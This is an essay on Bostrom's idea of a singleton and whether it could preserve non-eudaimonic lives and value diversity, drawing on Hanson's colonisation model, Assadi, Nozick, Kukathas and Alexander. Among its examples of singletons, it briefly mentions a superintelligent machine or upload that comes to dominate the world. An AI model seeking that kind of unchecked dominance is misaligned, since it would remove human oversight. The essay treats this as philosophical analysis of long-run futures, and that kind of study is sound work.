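# Non-eudaimonic lives and value diversity under a singleton

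## What a singleton is and what counts as a non-eudaimonic life

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into discussions of humanity's far future in the late 1990s. A world government would be one kind of singleton, but some singletons would have no government in the ordinary sense.

In his best-known use of the idea, Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, argued that unguided evolution among technologically advanced beings might gradually eliminate everything that humans care about, and that if so, only a singleton could prevent it. Such an order might seem bound to press everyone into one mould. Bostrom concludes otherwise. A singleton need not be a monolithic culture, he writes, and it could hold many forms of life, including some "that focus on non-eudaemonic goals". By "eudaemonic"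 he means, roughly, conscious and with room for things enjoyed for their own sake. (The more usual spelling is "eudaimonic".)

The claim raises the questions of whether a singleton could allow that much diversity and stay stable, and whether a good long-run future would have to preserve the diversity or only tolerate it. Neither question has a clear answer until the terms are defined. "Non-eudaimonic" is the least clear of them, because it covers at least three kinds of life that have very little in common.

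### What makes a world order a singleton

According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the agency at the top of a singleton has two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The agency must have no independent rivals within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations nearby. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

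Bostrom gives very different examples of what could have these powers, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and an "upload" (a human mind running on a computer) that becomes superintelligent and comes to dominate the world. Two further examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and together they make up the "agency". In the other, people adopt a moral code under which followers give preference to fellow followers. Once enough people live by it and can catch those who cheat, the holdouts do better by joining, and eventually everyone does. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every party would rather avoid.

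The most suggestive case for diversity is a superintelligent machine that the people in its domain would hardly ever notice. It would enforce certain background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leave daily life alone. Bostrom adds that such a machine might even work to increase the diversity in its domain if that helped it achieve its goals. More generally, he thinks a singleton could contain an enormous number of independent agents with different aims, much as a liberal democracy does.

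Some kinds of singleton allow more diversity of values than others. A singleton that arises because everyone converges on the same values could have any number of cuisines and body plans, but it has little room for anybody with radically different final goals, because the agreement is what makes it a singleton. A world republic doesn't depend on that agreement, so it can include people with such goals.

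Bostrom had insisted on this latitude from early on, in posts to an internet mailing list. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, another contributor, seemed to think a singleton implied an ecology without competition, Bostrom (1998) replied in September that a singleton could choose a "tooth-and-claw" ecology for its interior. He then defined a singleton as a power without external competition, constrained only by physical nature and by standards it imposes on itself. In October Bostrom (1998) speculated that a lone being at the highest level might contain vast numbers of minds. On 22 November, still looking for what he called a really good definition, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the concept did not imply unity of mind. It had more to do with global efficiency, and it left open what the efficiency was for. He suggested that a singleton might adopt the goal of letting humans and posthumans (the beings that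 humans might become through technology) pursue their own goals without coercion.

A week later another member of the list, Peter McCluskey (1998), proposed calling this "noncoercive world government", and remarked that the phrase probably sounded odd because it would be so hard to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires at once. He had a point, since an agency that controls taxation and territory coerces people in the ordinary sense of the word. A weaker version can survive the objection. The singleton would force people to pay taxes and keep the peace without forcing them to want one thing rather than another, which is roughly what liberal states aim to do.

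The definition also became stricter. The 1998 version mentioned only external rivals, so it easily allowed a tooth-and-claw ecology inside the singleton. By 2005 a singleton also had to be able to put down internal threats to its supremacy, which limited how dangerous the competitors in such an ecology could become to it.

### Bostrom's "eudaemonic" and Aristotle's eudaimonia

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents have two features: consciousness and what he calls "hobbyist interests". The second term comes from his comparison of some uploads to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. These uploads prefer to do their own arithmetic or make their own decisions, although they could hire specialised software to do it better, and they are less efficient as a result. His examples of eudaemonic activities are humour, love, game-playing, art, sex, dancing, philosophy, scientific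 discovery, food and drink, friendship, parenting and sport, each enjoyed for its own sake. He seems to think that what a mind is made of makes no fundamental moral difference, so a conscious mind on silicon can be as eudaemonic as one made of neurons.

The word comes from Greek philosophy, where it has a much more demanding meaning. *Eudaimonia* is usually translated as "happiness" or "flourishing", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that the term is evaluative and does not simply describe someone's state of mind. To call a person *eudaimon* is to judge that they are living well.

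In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle works out what living well consists in by asking whether human beings have a function, as flute-players and carpenters do. He concludes that our function is an active life of reason, since we share nutrition and growth with plants, and perception with animals such as horses and oxen. Just as a good lyre-player plays the lyre well, a good human being exercises reason well, so the human good is "activity of soul in accordance with virtue". Aristotle adds that this activity must continue over a complete life. Living well also requires friends, some wealth and some luck, because people without them have few opportunities to act virtuously.

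Many of Bostrom's eudaemonic agents would fail Aristotle's test. An upload that spent a thousand years on table tennis and jokes would easily pass Bostrom's, but Aristotle thought a life of mere enjoyment fit for beasts. In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he adds that a happy life requires exertion and does not consist in amusement. Both think a life must include something worth doing for its own sake. Aristotle dismisses the life of money-making because wealth is useful only for getting something else. In one of the futures Bostrom dreads, an economy of endless drudgery, agents would work without ever getting that something else.

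Bostrom sets a low standard and applies it to types of agent, whereas Aristotle judged whole lives. The low standard probably suits Bostrom's purpose better, because he wants societies to base laws and tax codes on the distinction, and governments could not assess a lifetime of virtue. But the word "eudaemonic" implies higher praise than his definition justifies. Calling a creature "non-eudaemonic" in his sense means only that it lacks consciousness or lacks pastimes. Whether its existence is worthless is a separate judgement, and the reasons for and against preserving it depend heavily on which of these it lacks.

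### Three kinds of life under one word

Some non-eudaimonic agents have no consciousness. In Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario, uploads first outsource their arithmetic, then hire modules to put their thoughts into words, and finally hand over their personal decisions to modules that scan their goals and manage their assets. Modules that share a standard work together more efficiently, which creates pressure to standardise. The result may be structures that are smarter and more intricate than anything alive today but have no consciousness, which Bostrom calls, in a sense, an uninhabited society. He compares its members to corporations and states, which most people value only for what they do for human beings and close down without remorse. A less extreme example of his is a non-sentient robot that owns property.

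Other agents are conscious, and their lives are joyless work. Bostrom imagines workers who toil without pause at drab, repetitive tasks, all to improve the eighth decimal of some measure of economic output. Because these workers are conscious, their moral position is almost the reverse of that of the robots, which could vanish without anyone losing anything. If the workers carry on, someone has to live those lives, so a person who cared about them might well want them to have different lives, or want there to be fewer such workers.

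Another case is contented, conscious beings with alien goals, meaning final goals that humans would not share or find worthwhile. An example is a community of minds whose great passion is arranging asteroids in order of mass. Nobody has enslaved or deceived them. They find the work beautiful and care little about music or friendship. Concern for their welfare is a reason to let them continue.

Bostrom gives no example of this kind, and it isn't clear that his term covers it. By the letter of his definition the asteroid sorters are eudaemonic: they are conscious, and they do something for its own sake, just as the knitter does. They become non-eudaemonic only if his list of human pleasures fixes what counts, instead of illustrating it. The nearest he comes to the case is a suggestion that future laws might forbid the building of powerful artificial intelligences with goals hostile to human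 values, and hostility is a different matter. (The sorters wish nobody any harm, though they would like the asteroids.)

The wording matters because Bostrom suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents. How somebody reads the list determines whether the sorters pay the tax or collect the subsidy.

Bostrom defines eudaemonic *agents*, but his claim about diversity concerns life forms that focus on non-eudaemonic *goals*, and a eudaemonic agent can have a non-eudaemonic goal. He assumes that some people alive today would, if they were uploads, happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to spread faster. Such a person is conscious and may be good company at first, but their goal leaves no room for play, and someone who pursues it for long enough may become one of the joyless workers by choice.

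### Value pluralism, value diversity and variety

It is easy to confuse three separate ideas: that a world has many kinds of life, that it has many values, and that a person believes in many values. A world with many kinds of life does not necessarily have many values, and someone who believes in many values does not necessarily want such a world.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), value pluralists in moral philosophy hold that there really are several distinct values, which don't reduce to one another or to a single "supervalue". Monists hold that there is only one ultimate value, such as pleasure. Pluralism doesn't imply relativism, the idea that all value systems are equally true, so a pluralist can think that many people are mistaken. It also differs from the political view, often called by the same name, about how far governments may restrict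 people's freedom to act on their values. One can defend toleration without accepting value pluralism.

A population has value diversity when its members hold and live by different values. This can be so whether or not pluralism about value is true. If pleasure were the only thing of value, a world full of monks, soldiers and mathematicians would still have value diversity, though many of them would be wrong about what is valuable. Pluralism could also be true in a world with no value diversity, where everybody cared about friendship, knowledge and beauty in exactly the same proportions.

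Variety here means the number of kinds of life that exist and how different they are from one another. It can be low where value diversity is high, as with human beings, who are a single species with thousands of creeds. Bostrom's outsourced economy might instead have great variety but little value diversity. Single modules, vast colonies of modules and minds of unfamiliar design would each fill a niche, but all of them would exist because they raise output, and they would differ little in their views of what life is for.

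Bostrom's remarks about life forms with non-eudaemonic goals concern variety and, to the extent that these beings have values, value diversity. He isn't asserting value pluralism, and his claim could be true even if pluralism were false.

### From permitting a way of life to guaranteeing it

A singleton could be more or less generous towards a way of life. It could permit that way of life by having no law against it, or protect those who live it from being robbed or destroyed by others. It could also subsidise them with resources they would not win in open competition, or guarantee that their way of life never disappears.

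People often treat permitting a way of life, protecting it, subsidizing it and guaranteeing its survival as if they were much the same, but they differ greatly. A language can lose its last speaker even if no law forbids it. Protection would not save it if the children preferred another language, and a subsidy for its poets might only slow the loss. To guarantee that the language survives, somebody must persuade the children to keep speaking it, prevent them from leaving the community, or bring new people into the world to speak it.

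Bostrom faces this difficulty with the lives he most wants to preserve. He says that for eudaemonic values to last, the original agents must either never die or change their preferences, or pass those preferences on undiluted to nearly all their offspring. Otherwise, converts must make up for every defector. Guaranteeing that joyless labour continues looks grim, since it could mean creating new workers whenever the old ones left for something better.

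Bostrom would rather tax outsourcing than ban it, and he would subsidise eudaemonic minds. The tax would be high enough to ensure that minds of this type continue to thrive. He aims to maximise the resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep those resources from falling to zero.

Bostrom would have a singleton allow non-eudaemonic agents, with conditions. He thinks many of them are harmless and many are highly useful, so a singleton would not need to eliminate them by making every niche hostile to them. He worries about those that would reduce the total room available to eudaemonic agents, and he raises the possibility of banning the creation of the most dangerous ones. The rest may have to pay for the subsidy that supports eudaemonic agents, and he does not guarantee that they will survive.

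The claim that a singleton could contain non-eudaimonic lives means only that it could permit them. Someone could accept everything Bostrom says and still deny that a good long-run future would have to preserve such lives. A singleton that allowed and taxed these ways of life, then let them disappear without regret, would still fit his description.

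## Models of competition and the case for a singleton

Bostrom wants a singleton to tax some kinds of agent and subsidise others because he fears that the wrong kinds would otherwise win. He rejects what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution and technology will keep improving life because they have done so up to now. He replies that this progress may have been luck. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before intelligent life evolved, all intelligent observers would still live on the remaining planets and see a history of progress. And even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable, the improvement might not continue.

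### How efficiency could remove minds and leisure

In the "mindless outsourcers" scenario, each task an upload hands over to a module saves it time or money, so every step makes sense for that upload. Consciousness disappears without anyone deciding to abolish it, because the scenario assumes that the modules work just as well without it.

The scenario also assumes that the most efficient unit of thought won't be a human-like mind. A human brain combines language, calculation and planning, but this may be the best arrangement only for brains made of neurons, which nobody can copy at will or connect to other brains at high speed. Without those limits, the best unit might be a single module or a vast colony of them. Bostrom admits that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and that both might need a decision-making module tailored to them. Modules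 then couldn't be standardised, and minds of roughly human size would stay competitive, but he sees no good reason to be confident of this outcome.

"All work and no fun" doesn't depend on the assumption about consciousness. The workers still have experiences but have lost their pastimes. People enjoy jokes, sport and sex because the tastes for them helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Those tastes might be a handicap in an economy where the best worker can copy itself a million times.

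### Why present leisure is weak evidence

Bostrom thinks people have more comfort and free time than ever, despite centuries of competition, because of a temporary mismatch between what they want and what would spread their genes. Someone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm or egg bank that would accept them. Hardly anyone does, because evolution gave us a desire for sex and a fondness for children, but very little desire for reproductive success itself.

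If technology and society froze in their present state, he expects that human preferences would adapt. People might come to want descendants for their own sake, or to feel an instinctive aversion to birth control. Cultural change could produce this shift before genetic change does. His example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and regards large families as a blessing. By his figures, Hutterite women have nine children on average.

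Rising incomes also depend on the mismatch. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population, and human populations grow slowly because people want few children and children take years to mature. Uploads would have no such delay. If a single upload's copies doubled every week, there would be more than four quadrillion within a year. Colonising space wouldn't help for long, because even settlers moving at the speed of light would add resources much more slowly than an exponentially growing population would use them. Without limits on copying, income would fall until it barely paid for another copy, and an upload with a time-consuming hobby might not earn enough to support itself.

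Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, adds that because technology now changes so fast, a practice that gives its users an edge has little time to displace the alternatives through selection before conditions change. If technological progress eventually slows or stops, the most competitive practices may have enough time to displace the rest.

More hopefully, play and art might survive as extravagant display. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a fit bird can bear, so peahens can trust it as a sign of fitness, and perhaps poetry and parties do something similar for people. Bostrom doesn't rule this out but gives reasons for doubt. Much display in nature is about attracting mates, which uploads that reproduce by copying wouldn't need. They might also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities, just as a bank today would rather see an applicant's accounts than their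 Rolex. And the displays that survive could easily be ones not worth having for their own sake, like the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying great quantities of wealth.

### Dying out and losing ground

One kind of agent can outcompete another in two senses. The losers may run out of resources and die out. Or they may survive indefinitely, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero.

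Suppose eudaimonic agents start with 99 of the world's 100 units of resources, and their holdings grow at a continuous rate of 2% a year. Their rivals start with one unit and grow at 5%. After *t* years, the ratio of the rivals' holdings to the eudaimonic agents' holdings is e^(0.03*t*)/99. The rivals catch up when this ratio reaches 1, after ln(99)/0.03, or about 153, years.

| Year | Eudaimonic holdings | Rivals' holdings | Eudaimonic share |
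|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 | 732 | 148 | 83% |
| 153 | 2,111 | 2,101 | 50% |
| 200 | 5,405 | 22,026 | 20% |
| 300 | 39,939 | 3,269,017 | 1.2% |

The eudaimonic agents never get poorer. They end up with about 400 times what they started with, but they fall behind their neighbours.

Bostrom would still call the outcome a disaster, because the rivals would have used up space, sunlight and matter that eudaimonic agents could have put to better use. That reasoning assumes limited resources. The growth in the table has no ceiling, so the rivals' millions need not have left anyone else with less. In a finite universe, the same shares would mean that rivals held nearly 99% of all resources, which would be a real loss even if they had stolen nothing.

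A singleton could stop the eudaimonic agents' share from shrinking with a levy that takes three percentage points off the rivals' growth. Both sides would then grow at 2%, and the shares would stay at 99 to 1 if the levy began at once, or at half each if the singleton waited 153 years. If the singleton pays the proceeds to the eudaimonic agents, a smaller levy is enough. When the two sides are equal, an annual levy of 1.5% on the rivals' wealth lowers their growth to 3.5% and raises the eudaimonic agents' growth to the same rate. If the rivals' share then rises above half, the payments become larger relative to the recipients' wealth, and the shares move back towards half each.

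Bostrom wants to maximise the *quantity* of resources that eudaimonic agents hold, whatever their share. They have more with 40% of 300 units, which is 120, than with all of 100 units, even though other agents hold the remaining 180. He would therefore leave many non-eudaimonic agents alone. Some of them, such as the property-owning robots, might enlarge the total enough to make up for the share they take, just as humans benefit from other species that pose no serious threat to them.

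Whether they do depends on what would have happened without them. If the eudaimonic agents would never have got beyond 100 units, the robots have made them 20 units richer. If they would have reached 300 more slowly by themselves, the robots have left them 180 poorer in the long run. A government applying this test would have to estimate that alternative history, possibly over thousands of years.

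### Why he would change the rules instead of banning the rivals

A society could keep non-eudaimonic agents from ever arising only by forbidding experiment and reorganisation, and Bostrom finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Advanced societies could probably prevent random copying errors, since an upload could check each copy against the original before running it. Bostrom thinks other sources of change are much harder to control. Modules may behave unexpectedly in new combinations, an enhancement may alter someone's character, and people may change as they grow up or hear a persuasive idea.

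Prevention would also be too late, since people who would give up leisure to multiply faster already exist, and in the table a minority of 1% was enough. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make these people disappear, so he gives prevention a minor role at most.

The remaining option is to change the fitness function, the conditions that decide which types multiply. Bostrom points out that laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help to determine who thrives, so a society that favours eudaimonic agents is changing what makes an agent fit rather than protecting weak agents from a natural order. He prefers taxing outsourcing to banning it because agents would still outsource the tasks where doing so brings the greatest returns.

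But why should anyone subsidise eudaimonic life? People who value it could pay for it themselves, as they pay for holidays. One reason Bostrom gives is theft. Very powerful non-eudaimonic agents might rob the others outright or, more subtly, get governments to pass laws that favour them. Another is the free-rider problem. A million people may all want eudaimonic agents to exist in the distant future, yet each knows that their own contribution would make almost no difference. They each spend the money on something else, and the eudaimonic type dies out although everybody would have preferred a common fund to preserve it. (Values may also drift over the generations, and a market has no particular tendency to correct that.)

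These are familiar economic arguments for taxes and police, and an ordinary state can provide both. The case for a singleton needs another step.

### Why an ordinary state might not be enough

The two sides in the table could be countries, one that taxes its most efficient agents to support music and friendship and another that maximises output. The first country has solved the problem within its borders, but it now grows more slowly than its neighbour, so selection between agents has become selection between countries. Bostrom adds that the damage might begin before any conquest, because a country that foresaw its defeat might cut back on eudaimonic activities to keep up. A singleton has no external competitors, so it can accept slower growth for the sake of other things.

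Bostrom thinks eudaimonic agents might survive an all-out war even without a singleton. Such a war would probably not be fought between separate eudaimonic and non-eudaimonic armies, and a coalition that needed recruits could offer eudaimonic agents good terms. If advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, the eudaimonic members of the winning side would be safe forever. But a permanent alliance that had defeated everyone else would itself be a kind of singleton, and Bostrom would prefer to form one without a war.

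Assadi disputes the claim that only a singleton could stop competition from deciding the future. He lists three conditions that could each do so: a world government, strong coordination among many independent parties, and a strong advantage for defence over attack. His example of coordination is the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them, and moved along one place each day. The fishers enforced the scheme themselves.

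These positions are closer than they look. Bostrom's singleton can be a stable alliance or a shared moral code, so a scheme like Alanya's would probably qualify if it covered every powerful agent and reliably stopped cheats. Assadi himself finds the boundary between a world government and strong coordination fuzzy.

A defensive advantage is an exception because it requires no agreement. Farming displaced hunting and gathering across most of the world's good land, but for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach remote islands such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean. The hunter-gatherers there didn't have to outproduce the farmers or reach an agreement with them. Nobody knows whether advanced technology will make every territory as hard to invade as those islands once were, but if it does, communities with inefficient habits could keep those habits.

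### A race to the stars

Bostrom worries about unclaimed territory as well as theft, because whoever expands fastest could take most of the universe before anyone owns it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modeled how such a race would affect its participants. He wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of aliens, but his model applies equally to our own descendants.

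In the model, small craft called seeds fly between "oases", such as stars. A seed that lands at a free oasis founds a colony, which grows for a while and then launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonies are autonomous, that their values vary or can change, that technology has stopped improving, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so that each belongs to whoever arrives first. He also assumes that the process has run long enough, over a wide enough region, for selection to take effect.

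Suppose a colony launches *N* seeds, and on average one in every *A* survives the flight. If we ignore collisions over occupied oases, each colony has an average of *G* = *N*/*A* successors. If successive generations are separated by a distance *x* and a time *T*, the frontier advances at speed *x*/*T*. The colonists at the very front are those who maximize *x*/*T* while keeping *G* at 1 or more.

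Hanson shows that at a stable frontier *G* is exactly 1. If each colony left more than one successor, some colonists could trade the surplus for slightly faster travel and become the new frontier. So if one seed in a thousand survives, each frontier colony launches a thousand and loses 999, and its growth at the oasis only offsets the losses between oases.

This outcome can arise without anyone wanting it. Colonists who stop to build concert halls fall behind the front, and after enough generations the front consists almost entirely of colonists who care most about staying there. Those who fall behind try to catch up rather than settle down, as long as they keep their ancestors' preferences. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

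The frontier colonists have no use for resources that can't support rapid growth, and Hanson allows that slower waves of settlers with quite different preferences might follow and live on the resources left behind. A second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would reach about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is roughly 0.49. Hanson did not model these later waves in detail, and he calls this omission perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis.

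The result also depends heavily on the absence of property rights. On a mailing list in March 1998, Hanson argued that such rights would be hard to enforce because frontier colonists already move as fast as anyone can sustain, so the resources needed to catch someone who has slipped ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. A singleton would therefore do best to solve this enforcement problem before anyone leaves, and Bostrom suggests that it could postpone wide colonisation until it knew how to keep its settlers loyal. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. This is close to Bostrom's view, although Hanson was describing what would happen rather than recommending a remedy.

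The effect of selection also depends on the number of generations. In Hanson's model, the hops between oases are short, so selection acts many times. *Space races*, a paper on how to colonise quickly, contrasts his model with long-range colonisation, which takes few generations and so gives evolutionary pressure much less opportunity to change the colonists.

### What good values would cost a coloniser

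Colonists with good values could perhaps race as hard as everyone else and enjoy themselves afterwards. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012. A self-replicating probe would have to carry engines, shielding, machinery and a vast store of technical and astronomical data. An instruction to create happy lives after the race might add a billionth to the data. Because data is only a small part of the load, this might slow the probe by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which light crosses in less than four days. Luck with dust and the spacing of stars would affect its progress far more.

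The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race to colonise them must end. If it went on forever, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually decide it. But as the end approaches, burning a whole star system to go slightly faster gains colonists less and less, and those who want the star for something else can stop. On this account, two civilisations that set out together, one that cares about happy lives and one that cares only about expansion, might each get about half of what they can reach.

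The figures are guesses about machines that don't exist, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor before good values became a serious burden in flight. A more important assumption is that the probes, or whoever controls them, will keep their purpose for billions of years without acting on it, although error-correcting codes would make accidental changes much rarer than mutations in living things. The probes or their controllers must also be able to hold what they have taken. Assadi doubts that we can count on either a lasting advantage for defence or a willingness to give up present consumption for benefits so far away. If the probes' control systems can feel anything, the race might also involve a great deal of joyless experience before the happy lives begin.

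The reply also works better for space than for the economy of uploads. A hobbyist can wait for the race through space to end at the last reachable galaxy, but competition between workers may never end. An upload that puts off knitting until the market stops rewarding efficiency may therefore never return to it. Bostrom mentions agents who survive only by permanently suppressing their eudaimonic inclinations.

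### Rivals who have nothing to bargain for

Futurists call the general idea behind this reply the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain resources, and differ only in how they use the resources later. Where it holds, competition gives neither side an advantage and can leave everyone worse off, as an arms race does, so everyone has a reason to agree to stop. Knitters and asteroid sorters racing for the same asteroid belt could reach such an agreement, because both want resources left for knitting or sorting when the race ends.

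An agreement to slow down for the benefit of all fails against a rival that values only expansion. Such an agent would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and it would gain nothing from the agreement. If burning galaxies does bring an advantage, colonists who want to use galaxies for something else must either burn them too or fall behind.

Less exotic agents can also have a competitive advantage. People who won't lie or steal may lose to people who will. Those who protect the weak have more to defend, and those who stop to check whether their plan causes suffering may arrive later than those who don't. An agent who doesn't mind if its descendants have different values doesn't need to use resources to keep them the same. None of these advantages depends on the weight of a payload, so Shulman's reply doesn't apply to them.

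This worry is easy to overstate, because one can always invent a rival with exactly the right advantage. Someone would still have to create agents that wanted only to expand, or such agents would have to evolve. But good intentions and clever bargaining wouldn't be enough against them. Others would have to stop people from creating them or keep them from growing powerful, which takes a degree of control that is itself frightening. A society that avoided the bleak competitive future could still become stagnant or tyrannical. Bostrom acknowledges that although a singleton would reduce some risks, it might make it more likely that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent.

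How much control is worth accepting depends partly on how bad the competitive future would be, which is unclear. Agents who expand across galaxies would have to be very intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, they would be conscious too, and cooperation might survive because it is useful. Competition might also produce an ever-changing ecology of strategies and body plans, with more variety than a cautious singleton would allow, or it might repeat one optimal design everywhere. Nobody understands consciousness well enough to say which features of a good life would accompany intelligence and which would disappear once they became a competitive disadvantage.

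### From a possible future to a probable one

Assadi offers a way to turn the argument into a probability. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. If such a future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least as high as the probability that all three are missing. One multiplies the chance of no world government by the chance of no strong coordination given no world government, and then by the chance of no defensive advantage given neither of the others. Somebody who put each of these at one half would get 12.5%. To get down to one in a thousand, they would have to put each at one tenth. (He sets aside the possibility that humanity dies out first, which would lower the figure.)

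Assadi doesn't recommend any particular numbers, and he calls nearly all the specific material in his paper very speculative. He argues that people who dismiss an evolutionary future need to be very confident about at least one of the three conditions. Bostrom, who claims even less, says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that his bleak scenarios are the default, and his conclusion about the singleton applies only if they are.

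Winning also doesn't prove that the winners deserved it. Early farmers were less well nourished and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, as Assadi notes, yet farming spread because it fed more people on the same land. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than the mammals, but its victory would not be a good thing. Losing doesn't prove merit either, because the outcome in all these models depends on growth rates. The asteroid sorters would lose for the same reason as the knitters, and growth rates are no reason to rescue one and not the other.

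## What a permissive singleton would have to allow and forbid

Because a singleton has no rivals, it could preserve inefficient ways of life, but someone would have to decide which ones to accept and on what terms. Bostrom lists possible measures without developing them into a full system of rules. They include taxes and subsidies, limits on what entities without consciousness or pastimes may own, and a ban on creating agents with "human-unfriendly values or psychopathic tendencies". He doesn't explain whether unfriendly values would include something like a passion for sorting asteroids.

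Political thinkers have worked for decades on a smaller version of this problem, which is how people who disagree deeply about how to live can share one legal order. Three of their designs come close to what Bostrom needs, but they give the central authority quite different amounts of power.

### Three designs for a world of many communities

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick starts from a fantasy in which you can imagine any world and live in it, but every rational being in your world has the same power and may leave for a world of its own. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would prefer and think would last. A world in which you were king and everyone else was your slave would not be stable, because the slaves would all leave for the same world without you. More generally, no group in a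 stable world could secede and make all its members better off. The inhabitants of each world would compete with those of other worlds for new members, but would not admit anyone who made them worse off overall.

For the real world, Nozick replaces these worlds with a wide range of communities that people may found, join (if the members will have them) and leave. A community may censor books, restrict sex or make everyone share their income equally, and it needn't let members opt out of a rule and stay. A central authority stops communities from seizing one another's people or goods, settles disputes between them and enforces each person's right to leave. Nozick thinks this authority is the minimal state he defends on other grounds earlier in the book. By 2001, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he held a similar view, that a society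 could coercively demand only respect for a set of negative rights. He left some hard questions open, such as what people who leave owe to a community that paid for their education, and how children would learn about the alternatives.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wants no such centre. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy of authorities. In *Plato and Hobbes*, he also objects to Plato's image of society as a ship whose passengers have little choice but to trust whoever can navigate.

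Kukathas's central concern is freedom of conscience. Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, explain that he would let people associate with whomever they wish and leave when they wish, and would have groups tolerate one another. He forbids slavery and physical coercion, but otherwise a group may be as illiberal as it likes, and it has no duty to teach its members how to choose between ways of life. Kukathas concedes that female genital mutilation and the physical oppression of women could continue in such an order, and that children would be at the mercy of their groups. This is hard to reconcile with his ban on physical coercion. He also denies minority groups any special rights to protect their cultures, as Norton (2003) points out in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, so he would probably have little sympathy for Bostrom's subsidies.

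An archipelago with nobody in charge would not normally be a singleton, but it could become one if its members reliably enforced a shared moral code of mutual toleration. Without enforcement, the islands could still race one another for unclaimed space.

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) restores a central government and gives it many more duties. In the post, a wizard reveals an undiscovered chain of islands, and like-minded people sail off to found whatever societies they want. The central government, UniGov, keeps an army to stop communities from invading each other. It also deals with pollution that crosses borders and keeps out media that a community doesn't want. UniGov gives a free ticket to anyone who wishes to leave a community and punishes whoever tries to stop them. It regulates child-rearing and sends a teacher to every community,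 so that each child learns about the other islands and how to reach them. The capital admits everyone. UniGov levies taxes, and it may charge extra to people who use one community's expensive schools and then move somewhere with lower taxes.

### Obedience built into the colonists

Nozick and Alexander need a central authority strong enough to stop wars between communities. Bostrom goes further. To be sure of lasting, he writes, a singleton would have to regulate its domestic affairs so that "no internal challenges to its constitution could arise". Liberal states don't need this much control. For example, a monarchy can let republicans campaign for its abolition, as long as the police and courts can stop them from abolishing it by force. A state that has to prevent challenges from arising at all must also concern itself with what people want.

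Distance makes the stricter requirement harder to avoid. News of a revolt a thousand light years away would take a thousand years to arrive, and the response would take at least another thousand, so the rebels would have at least two millennia to prepare. In a note, Bostrom proposes giving every coloniser a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of these laws might require colonisers to ensure that their progeny share this desire. The standards for checking this would improve with technology, and the probability of defection would approach zero.

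It isn't quite enough for the chance that a colonist lacks the desire to approach zero, because the number of colonists may be growing. Suppose the first generation has a million colonists, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of lacking the desire. The expected number of defectors is 0.001. If the population then doubles each generation while the chance halves, the expected number stays at 0.001, so about one defector appears every thousand generations indefinitely. If the chance instead falls to a third of its previous value each generation, the expected total over all generations is only 0.003. So reliability has to improve faster than the population grows, unless the singleton can tolerate a few defectors, which it probably could if their loyal neighbours outnumbered them.

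How much diversity would survive depends largely on the basic law. If it only forbids attacks on others, requires everyone to pay their taxes and preserves the desire to obey, colonists could differ about nearly everything else, including whether to live as monks or sort asteroids. They could even think the law foolish and campaign to change it, since people can want to obey a law without wanting to keep it as it is. But the rule about progeny would have to be beyond amendment, or a majority could lawfully repeal it and end the guarantee.

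The colonists could not include anyone who recognises no authority above their own god or judgement. Such people may be few, but they matter a great deal to Kukathas, who wants nobody to have to act against their conscience. A built-in desire to obey meets this requirement only literally, since someone has adjusted the colonists' conscience in advance so that they never act against it.

Bostrom answers the charge of rigidity by arguing that a singleton need not prohibit novelty and experiment, since it could intervene later if something went wrong. This is a good answer for experiments that develop slowly and within the singleton's reach, such as a commune that tries to abolish money, which can do little damage before anyone notices. The answer is weaker for anything that spreads faster than the singleton can react, and for a distant colony, which is why Bostrom needs built-in obedience there.

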